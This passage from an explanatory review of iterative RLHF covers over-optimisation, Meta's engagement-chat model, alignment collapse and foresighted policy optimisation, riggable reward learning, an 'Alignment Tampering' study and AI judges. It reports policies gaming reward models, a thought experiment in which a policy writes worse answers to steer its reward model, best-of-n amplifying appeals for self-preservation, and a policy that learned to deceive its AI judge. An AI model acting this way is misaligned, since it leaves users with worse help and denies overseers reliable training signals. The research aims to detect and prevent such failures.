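Covering the distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gain. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single round peaked at d = 10.3 with a gain of 3.1. Four rounds over the same distance add 0.3 × 10.3 × log 4 = 4.3, for a total of about 7.4.

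In this formula, iteration helps only by changing β, which Gao and colleagues link mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. It doesn't reduce the losses they link to α, such as those from selecting on random noise in the scores.

At d = 10.3, the four-round policy still has room to improve. Each of its rounds could cover 10.3 before over-optimising, which gives a total distance of 41 and a gain of 12.4. With k rounds, the peak distance and the best attainable gain are both k times their single-round values. The best gain would be 31 for ten rounds and 309 for a hundred.

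The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but answers to a simple question can't keep improving for a hundred rounds. As the room for improvement shrinks, α should fall. β may rise if better responses are also harder to rank, as Bai and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest.

The formula also assumes that the policy's total distance from its starting point is the sum of the distances it moves in each round. This is true if every round pushes the policy in the same direction, at least in the simple case of normally distributed rewards. If the second round changes different traits from the first, the total distance is smaller than the sum.

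Very short rounds cause a further problem. Because log k has no upper limit, the formula predicts an unlimited gain as a fixed distance is split into more and more rounds. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of one, even a perfect reward model gains only √2 × d, or 14.6 at d = 10.3, and the formula exceeds this beyond about 41 rounds. Gao and colleagues say their single-round formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They therefore expect the result for repeated rounds to hold only up to some maximum k, which they leave for others to find.

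### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, and the gold model labelled them. They then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds.

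Their most reliable scheme pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model every time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

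Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved well beyond the responses in the latest comparisons. Each new reward model was therefore reliable over a wider range of responses than the last, but still became unreliable outside that range.

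Pooling all rounds gave the best gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but by the fourth round the pooled dataset held four times as many comparisons as the first round's. A second scheme shows the effect of freshness more clearly, because it used only the latest 1,000 comparisons each time and also restarted the policy. It still did much better in round four than in round one with the same amount of data, so the improvement came from which responses the gold model compared. A fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Wolf and colleagues attribute the rest of pooling's advantage to the larger dataset. A laboratory that already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less from pooling.

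At 70 million parameters, combining the reward models from different rounds brought little benefit over using the latest one alone, whether the method was to average their scores, take the lowest score or average their weights. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked considerably better, and by the fourth round their results were close to those of pooling.

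Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies improved every time when their reward models also learned from data sampled across all rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to the loss of variety after long optimisation, which leaves PPO with few different responses to select from. Starting from a blend of the last round's initial and final weights worked better than continuing, particularly with the larger reward model, but the most over-optimised runs still did not recover.

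Fresh comparisons can repair the reward model and still leave the policy damaged. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but loses its earlier progress.

These experiments don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula. The formula assumes that each round starts where the last one ended, whereas restarted policies don't accumulate distance. Pooling also changes the amount of data from round to round, so α and β should not stay constant. Wolf and colleagues did not estimate either.

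The failure of the continued policies is also consistent with the formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a round that overshoots to d = 30 loses 0.6 points, and four such rounds lose 2.4. A direct test would keep the total distance fixed and vary only the number of rounds.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025 to play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team gathered conversations with recent models, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and updated the reward model with the new comparisons. The goal was to increase engagement, which is not the same as giving people better answers.

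The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators about replies to recorded conversations. Each model had learned from all batches up to the date in the first column.

| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
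| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A month-old reward model was already of limited use on new comparisons. When annotators judged replies during live chats, accuracy on later batches was just 50–55%, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining raised accuracy to 63–67% on the newest live batch and 72–74% on the newest recorded one, with little or no loss on older batches.

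These figures support the case for fresh labels, but other things changed between batches besides the policy's responses. Users brought new conversations, and Meta adjusted some of its questions to annotators, although it tried to keep the guidelines consistent.

Label noise can also hide the benefit of retraining. In a separate test, three annotators judged every pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, accuracy stayed between 59% and 60%.

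An A/B test gave more direct evidence that recent data matters. The team trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Recent prompts increased engagement depth (how much active users used the product) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly people used it) by 1.6%. However, the test varied the prompts used for RL, not the comparisons used to train the reward model.

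Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, for which engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Yet on user conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%, which could have served as a warning.

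Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-optimised the reward model, even though they had collected new data throughout. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. This keeps each round short, in line with the reasoning behind Gao and colleagues' formula. The next three versions increased engagement again.

We can't tell how much of the overall improvement came from fresh comparisons, because the team also made other changes. For instance, adding image generation increased engagement breadth by 1.7% in one A/B test, and a different RL method increased it by 1.5% in another.

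The project also revealed an error that a better reward model would not have fixed. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the policy could not earn reward by adding any. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. Nie and colleagues think the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they began cleaning the prompts as well.

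### Reusing old comparisons

New labels cost money and take time, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama looked for a way to get more out of the old ones. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

$$w = \frac{\pi_k(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_k(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

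where π₀ is the original policy, π_k is the current one, and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses. If both responses have become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much. The formula needs no term for the labeller's choice, because people's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. With enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's own responses.

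When data is limited, reweighting can let a few comparisons dominate. In the rare-fault example, about two of the 1,000 original pairs contain one faulty and one ordinary response. If the developer reweights the original pairs to match best-of-1,000, those two carry 77% of the total weight. One careless label could then distort the reward model, whereas 465 fresh comparisons would average out many such mistakes.

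Long responses make the weights even more extreme. If each word in a 100-word response becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 131 times as likely, and a pair of these responses gets a weight of about 17,000. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. This makes training stable but removes most of the correction.

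The researchers trained policies in two or three stages, reweighting the comparisons and moving the KL reference to the latest policy between stages. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels and evaluate the results. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the dataset's reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO instead of PPO, the win rate was 79.8% with their method and 64.9% without it. The gains on general instructions were smaller, for example 69.5% compared with 66.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

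Much of this improvement came from moving the reference. In single runs, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model raised that to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% across different weight settings, with no clear pattern, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The experiment shows that developers can get more from old comparisons, but it gives only modest support for reweighting.

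The method also requires the original policy's probability for every response, so it can't use comparisons of responses from unknown models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another method, DIAL, which keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. DIAL sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set. But neither method collects human judgments of the new responses, so the reward for any kind of response missing from the old comparisons is still a guess.

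### Mistakes that labellers repeat

Fresh comparisons let people judge the new responses, but people may judge them badly. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose honest answers, but they still often preferred answers with broken web links. On a sample of comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

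Suppose an invented link makes an answer half a point worse, but labellers rarely click on links and judge the answer to be 0.75 points better. The first reward model was trained on few answers with links, and it gives an answer two extra points for including one. As the policy starts to include more invented links, fresh comparisons bring that estimate down to 0.75, which reduces the error from 2.5 points to 1.25. Later rounds measure the labellers' preference more precisely but don't remove the remaining error, so the policy keeps inventing links.

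Simulations like Wolf and colleagues' can't show the errors that fresh comparisons leave, because the same gold model supplies the labels and judges the final policy. An A/B test can also miss these errors if users like the trait that misled the labellers.

User feedback has consistent biases. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. People also tend to reward the final answer rather than the clarifying question that made it possible. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favours wordy answers over useful questions, and collecting millions more ratings would not correct this. Meta used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples, not in the RL reward.

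To correct errors like these, developers have to change how people judge responses. For example, annotators could check whether links work before choosing an answer. When Meta's model began to overuse emojis around version 12, the team changed its annotator guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell in later versions.

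## When the policy's own responses shape the next reward model

In iterative RLHF, labellers judge only what the policy writes, so any change in the policy changes the next reward model's training data and therefore the reward used to train the policy in the following round. This feedback can correct errors in the reward model, for example when the policy starts to exploit a fault and new comparisons expose it, but it can also preserve an error if the policy stops writing the responses that would reveal it.

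### When the choice of responses matters

What the policy writes affects the reward model's scores unless people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can represent their preferences exactly, and there are unlimited comparisons of every kind. Under these conditions, the comparisons imply the same score gap between two responses, however often the policy writes them.

Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. A is the best response because it beats both others, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures. IPO, a relative of DPO, effectively scores each response by its average win rate against the responses in the data. If 90% of those responses are C, with the rest split evenly between A and B, A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 90%, so B ranks first. If 90% are B instead, with the rest split evenly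 between A and C, A's is still 55% but B's falls to 52%, so A ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that for some consistent rankings of three or more responses, the choice of data can put the best response in any position except the last.

They also show that a better policy can widen the gap between the scores of good responses. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and both beat C 99% of the time. The average win rates of A and B differ by one percentage point when 90% of the responses in the data are C, and by nine when only 10% are. At the same optimisation strength, the policy then favours A over B much more, which helps it find the best response but also makes its responses less varied.

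### The policy as leader

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by choosing how to write, and the reward model follows by fitting people's judgments of the result:

$$F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\theta, \phi)$$

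Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J is the usual RLHF objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. L is the reward model's loss on the policy's responses, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that minimises L.

The order of moves is a modelling choice. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a 2026 survey, describes an earlier method, STA-RLHF, that also makes the policy the leader, so the policy has to anticipate how the reward model will change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reverses the order, so the designer of the reward model leads and has to anticipate how the policy will exploit the reward.

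Because θ affects F both directly and through the reward model, the full gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\, \partial \theta}$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the "parameter-steering" gradient, measures how a change in the policy would affect its average score by altering the retrained reward model. At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to φ is zero. It must stay zero when θ changes, and this condition gives the expression for dφ*/dθ.

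Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient is the same as running ordinary RLHF with a different reward for each response:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

I(x,y) measures how the reward model's parameters would shift if this response had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector ḡ measures how the policy's average score changes with those parameters. Their product is therefore how much adding this response to the data would change the policy's average score.

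For example, suppose a policy writes good answers worth 1 point and bad answers worth 0 equally often, and the reward model can't tell them apart. If people rate single answers, as in the paper's simplest setting, the reward model scores both kinds at 0.5. The ordinary gradient is zero because the scores are equal. But each unit of extra weight on good answers raises the shared score by 0.5, and each unit on bad answers lowers it by the same amount. Adding these effects to the shared score gives effective rewards of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for good answers and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for bad ones, which are the true rewards.

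### What "alignment collapse" means

Standard RLHF leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for how the policy's responses change the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and that retraining the reward model on those responses reinforces its errors. They call this alignment collapse.

With correct labels, however, retraining on an overrated response normally lowers its score. This matches the paper's informal account, in which the policy has shifted to a new error by the time the reward model corrects the last one. Retraining keeps rewarding the same mistake only if the labels are wrong or the reward model can't fit them.

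In the paper's simplest simulation, the reward model can't fit the labels. The policy chooses a list of 50 numbers, and the true utility peaks at one point and falls off quickly on all sides. The reward model is linear with no constant term, so its score has no peak and keeps rising in some direction. If the policy has overshot the true peak but its utility is still positive, a line fitted to that utility slopes upwards and keeps pushing the policy outwards.

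Gauthier and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process settles beyond the best point. If the reward model initially points straight at the best point and its weights don't decay, their formula with the simulation's settings puts the policy 5.0 units from the origin. Its true utility there is about 5, compared with 10 at the best point, which is 3.5 units from the origin.

This end point is stable, meaning further retraining would not move it, but it is not the best available. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a general theory of models that change the data on which they are later retrained, and shows that retraining converges to a stable point if, among other conditions, the data change smoothly enough with the model. Otherwise, a stable point may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example where the best prediction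 is ½ but retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

To restore the missing part, Gauthier and colleagues add a correction to the policy's reward, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). The exact correction requires inverting an enormous matrix, so they approximate it by

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

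where U is the true reward. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. It has the most effect when training on a response would change that response's score a lot.

For comparisons, the method replaces r − U with the reward model's overconfidence. If the reward model predicts that a response will win a comparison 90% of the time, but it actually wins 60% of the time, the overconfidence is 0.3.

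Developers don't know the true reward, so the paper also offers a version based on how the last update changed the scores. If retraining lowered a response's score, the reward model was probably overrating it. For single ratings, this "lookahead" correction is the new score minus the old one. The version for comparisons uses the change in the score gap between two responses. In the language-model experiment described below, its estimates of overconfidence had the right sign 93% of the time.

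In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the ordinary policy approached the best point and then drifted away. The policy with the correction, which used the true reward, settled close to that point.

The language-model experiment started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and ran for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt. The ordinary method chose the answer with the highest reward, and FPO added its correction before choosing. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen answer. Only the final layer of the reward model was updated, using a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama.

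The table shows the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a Qwen model as the judge.

| Correction | Wins against ordinary method | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With access to true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead, without access | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

If each tie counts as half a win, the win rates are 61.3% and 52.5%. The second result is only weak evidence of improvement. A one-sided test gives p = 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057, and neither accounts for variation between training runs, since each method had only one run.

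The "true preferences" in this experiment came from the frozen Llama model, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. Since the policy started as the same model, the first correction favoured answers typical of the starting policy, much as a KL penalty would. The policy update had no explicit KL penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the 63.2% came from foresight and how much from staying close to the original model.

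Caution may explain some of the wins too. The judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, and the policy with the first correction sometimes declined to answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it gave no figure, while the ordinary policy said about 2%. But it also declined to say which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, a question the ordinary policy answered correctly. The comparison covers only the finished models, so we don't know whether the ordinary policy ever got worse during training, as the word "collapse" implies.

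### Small reward models and short memories

The formula for dφ*/dθ assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl, so that each policy leads to exactly one best reward model. Neural network losses generally lack this property. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points along a training run of their small network and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point. Even so, the approximate correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as one that used the inverted matrix. The approximation therefore seems reasonable in this simulation, though the theorem behind it does not strictly apply.

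The paper's tests suggest two simpler ways to avoid collapse. One is to use a larger reward model. Increasing its two layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the problem without any correction. The other is to keep the full history of responses, which brought the ordinary policy close to the best point. Keeping the latest 500 responses instead of only the latest one did not reliably help.

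These tests make the findings easier to reconcile with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose most successful scheme pooled the comparisons from every round. Collapse looks more like a risk when the reward model is too small for the task or forgets what it has learned than a general result of repeating RLHF. The reward model in the language-model experiment had both weaknesses to some degree, because only its last layer could be trained and it learned from each comparison as it arrived.

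### When the labels are biased

Foresight helps when labels are correct, as a simple case shows. Suppose people rate single responses, and the reward model fits the ratings by least squares with an adjustable constant term. Fitting sets the constant so that the average score equals the average rating, since otherwise shifting it would reduce the error. A policy that maximises its average score after retraining therefore maximises its average rating. If ratings equal the true reward, the policy also maximises its average true reward, which is what developers want.

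If ratings equal the true reward plus a bias, the policy that maximises the ratings also maximises that sum. FPO would then correct the reward model's errors in predicting the ratings, but not the bias in the ratings themselves.

In the earlier example of invented links, labellers add 0.75 points for a link that makes an answer worse. Once the reward model also adds 0.75 points, their labels no longer correct it, even though it still overrates links.

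FPO could even speed up the spread of a bias. If the reward model has not yet learned to add anything for links, the labels imply that its score for them is 0.75 too low. The correction then becomes a bonus, and the policy starts adding invented links before the reward model gives them higher scores. The lookahead version has the same problem because it rewards any response whose score has just risen, whether from quality or bias. Gauthier and colleagues did not test biased labels.

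### Could a policy gain by steering its reward model?

A policy that anticipates retraining could, in principle, write worse responses now to get a reward model that gives higher scores later. The argument about ratings rules this out in its simple setting, because the average score can't rise unless the average rating does. That argument doesn't apply to comparisons, because they determine only the differences between scores.

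Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, giving w to a long answer, 0 to a medium one and −w to a very short one. The policy writes only long answers, and labellers find them exactly as good as the medium answers they are compared with. The reward model learns w = 0, so the policy's average score is 0.

Now the policy replaces 10% of its answers with useless, very short ones, which lose every comparison. The labels are all correct, and the best fit is w = 0.20 because longer answers now win more often. The policy's average score rises to 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.16, although its answers have become worse. If we ignore the KL penalty, the full gradient would push the policy towards this change.

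Ordinary RLHF has no such incentive because it treats the reward model as fixed. The approximate form of FPO would also penalise the useless answers, since it accounts only for how training on a response changes that response's own score. The approximation is therefore safer than the exact formula in this example.

Before iterative RLHF became common for language models, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that pursue a reward while still learning what it is. In its main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and reward is easier to earn as a banker. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

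"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it learns. Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition than unriggability, because it requires that what the agent learns depend only on facts about its environment. For example, if an agent learns its reward by asking a parent and both parents always agree, asking either one reveals their shared view.

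They also trained agents in a small grid world, taking the mother's answer as the correct goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking and went for the banker's money. The agent calculated that this was worth 4.9 points, because it remained unsure of its goal, but the correct reward was −0.1. An agent that pursued the mother's answer would have earned 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal as what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In RLHF, this might mean training the reward model only on comparisons of a fixed policy's responses, but developers would then lose the benefit of comparing responses from newer policies. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Most iterative RLHF can be modified in this way.

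*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changes to a learning algorithm can reveal an incentive to influence future data. Its remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel and moves them between copies of the environment, so that each learner seldom encounters the effects of its own influence. An RLHF version could train several policies and pair each with a reward model trained on another policy's responses. It would offer less protection if all the policies influenced the reward models in the same way.

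### When an unwanted trait comes with better answers

A policy can also shape its reward model without anticipating anything. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that answers with an unwanted trait, mentioning "AI", tended to be better than answers without it. The experiment doesn't depend on the model knowing about its training, although the paper's title suggests intent.

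The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response had the trait in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected response had it in 0.1%. The figures were similar when 20 people judged responses to 1,000 prompts, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

When the researchers showed the labeller, GPT-4.1, pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But the training data recorded only which response won, not why. The reward model learned to favour the keyword itself, and scored the version containing it higher in 77% of matched pairs.

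Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for quality and *b* points for mentioning AI. If the better response always mentions AI and the worse one never does, the comparisons determine only the sum *a* + *b*. A sum of 2 could mean two points for quality and none for mentioning AI, or one point for each. In the second case, a poor answer can earn a point just by mentioning AI.

Under PPO, the share of responses with the trait rose from 19% to 100%, and DPO produced the same result. Best-of-n raised it from 20% to 60% at n = 16. The responses also improved, as judged by GPT-4.1, so a developer tracking only the win rate would have seen a successful run. Best-of-n also amplified nine other traits, including promotion of Nike, sexist propaganda and the model's appeals for its own preservation.

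Best-of-16 sampling tripled the trait's frequency, from 11% to 33%, even when answers with the trait were only slightly better, but the trait did not spread when those answers were no better.

### Two ways for the trait to spread

The reward model's bias was only part of the problem. Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-n with four independent reward models, which all usually preferred the version without the keyword in matched pairs. The trait still spread because the policy's best answers contained it. Even a perfect reward would have this effect, since a trait spreads when responses that have it score higher on average, whatever the reason, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy.

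The researchers isolated the reward model's contribution by using the biased comparisons to train two other policies, whose answers showed no link between the trait and quality. At the point in PPO training with the highest win rate, the trait had risen from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the rise to 100%, but the comparison is inexact because the models and stopping points differ.

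A correct reward model would therefore not be enough if the policy rarely writes good answers without the trait. The policy would also need to learn to write them, either from example responses or by exploring more widely.

### Why later comparisons say little about the trait

Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of RLHF. After each round, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked its responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy from the initial model.

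In the first three rounds, the trait quickly spread to nearly every response. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly. The table shows how the pooled comparisons changed.

| Which response has the trait | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the preferred one | 41.2% | 28.5% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
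| Both | 3.1% | 34.4% | 49.7% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| Neither | 55.6% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Once almost every response has the trait, most comparisons are between two responses that have it, and these can't show whether people like it. If the trait adds b points to both scores, b cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The labeller preferred answers without the keyword, but the policy no longer generated the pairs that would have shown this, in which only one answer contained it.

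The percentages suggest that the new comparisons diluted the old evidence without contradicting it. Multiplying them by the dataset size shows that pairs with the trait only in the preferred response actually increased, from about 2,110 to 2,590, while pairs with it only in the rejected response stayed at six to eight. About 95% of the 10,240 new pairs had the trait in both responses.

Hahm and colleagues attribute the late slowdown to the falling share of pairs that favour the trait. Pairs in which both answers have the trait may also help indirectly, because the reward model can learn from them how much quality matters on its own and so give less weight to the trait. But a less biased reward model can't fully explain the slowdown, because the unbiased ones spread the trait too. The later reward models, trained mostly on pairs of good answers, may have become worse at separating the initial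 model's good answers from its bad ones. That would explain why quality also improved more slowly.

Errors are harder to correct with fresh comparisons in this case because the responses with the trait deserved to win. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, an overrated response could still lose to a better one, and repeated rounds narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Developers could learn what people think of the trait by asking them to compare two versions of the same answer, one with the trait and one without, but they would need to know which trait to look for. They could also keep some responses from earlier policies in the comparisons. In this experiment, however, the earlier responses without the trait were mostly poor, so the trait would still be correlated with quality.

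Preferred and rejected responses can become similar in quality, just as they can in a particular trait. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO learns little when the two are nearly identical. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem over repeated rounds, with the DPO gradient shrinking towards zero as the responses become more alike. It keeps the pairs different by taking the rejected responses from an earlier model. This can also preserve an unwanted difference. In the main DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, the rejected responses came from the original model, so the comparisons kept favouring the trait.

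### Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant traits

Hahm and colleagues also tested three methods that should make reward models harder to exploit. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can retain, to make it discard details that don't help predict preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial comparisons in which the losing response comes from a different prompt, so that a trait that appears in both responses stops predicting the winner.

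| Method | Prefers the trait in matched pairs | Highest share with the trait under PPO | Highest win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoRM | 87% | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 97% | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 63% | 67% | 70% |

None of these methods stopped the trait without losing much of the improvement in quality. With WARM, the reward model's bias was worse than the ordinary model's 77%. The models WARM averaged had all learned from data in which the trait predicted the winner, so they shared the bias. The trait also helped predict preferences, so InfoRM's objective gave little incentive to discard it. RRM reduced the bias in matched pairs, but in its expanded dataset the trait still appeared more than twice as often in winning responses as in losing ones.

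Under best-of-n, the three methods behaved almost identically, and both the trait and quality increased with n. A test for detecting the problem flagged prompts whose responses fell into two distinct groups with different rewards, but 56% of the flagged prompts were false alarms.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a link strong enough to cause this kind of spread. Hahm and colleagues created their link deliberately and left the question open. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained to favour truthful answers also showed a political bias, so some links between quality and other traits may arise unintentionally. In their own tests, adding biased pairs to an ordinary preference dataset amplified the trait under best-of-n once those pairs made up 5% of the total.

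## Rounds judged by AI instead of people

In iterative RLHF, a language model can replace the labellers by reading a prompt and two responses and picking the better one. This makes labels cheap enough to collect in every round. The model is also fairly consistent. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flipped 8% of its verdicts when it answered with some randomness. In the repeat test described earlier, people changed their choice in 32% of cases.

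But a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes. A model that overrates confident answers will overrate them every time, and this bias can grow from round to round.

An AI judge that is separate from the policy and stays fixed has the same faults in every round. If developers retrain it on new human labels, people can correct the faults they notice. When a policy judges its own responses, training changes both how it writes and how it judges, and nothing outside the loop checks its judgments.

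### AI and human labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 once on labels from people and once on labels from the largest version. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and those from the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a separate test of harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% before training. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two brought no improvement over human labels alone.

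The judge did not need to be larger than the policy. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, evaluators still preferred the trained policy's summaries 68% of the time.

Because people did the final judging, the policies can't have scored well just by matching an AI evaluator's preferences. Both trained policies wrote longer responses, which people may also favour, but they still beat the starting model after a correction for length. The comparison covered only one round of labelling, so it can't show how a judge's errors affect training over several rounds.

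### Errors that judges share

An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that most AI judges favoured whichever answer came first, and that they could prefer longer answers that were no better. Developers can reduce the effect of order by asking the judge again with the answers swapped, as Lee and colleagues did. Researchers often say that judges also favour models like themselves, but the 2023 study had too little data to settle this.

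In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen judges to reproduce the scores that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave to responses. They then trained policies against the small judges and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, every policy ended up with high scores from its own judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

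Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the problem remained in at least one of them. When the researchers read its responses, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what users asked. It also deceived GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Without that step, a judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often, but policies trained against such judges scored well only with the judges used to train them. The small reasoning judges may therefore have learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its good judgment. GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, so the experiment can't show whether an unrelated judge would have detected the deception. A high score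 from a second AI judge is weak evidence of improvement, especially if the two judges are related.
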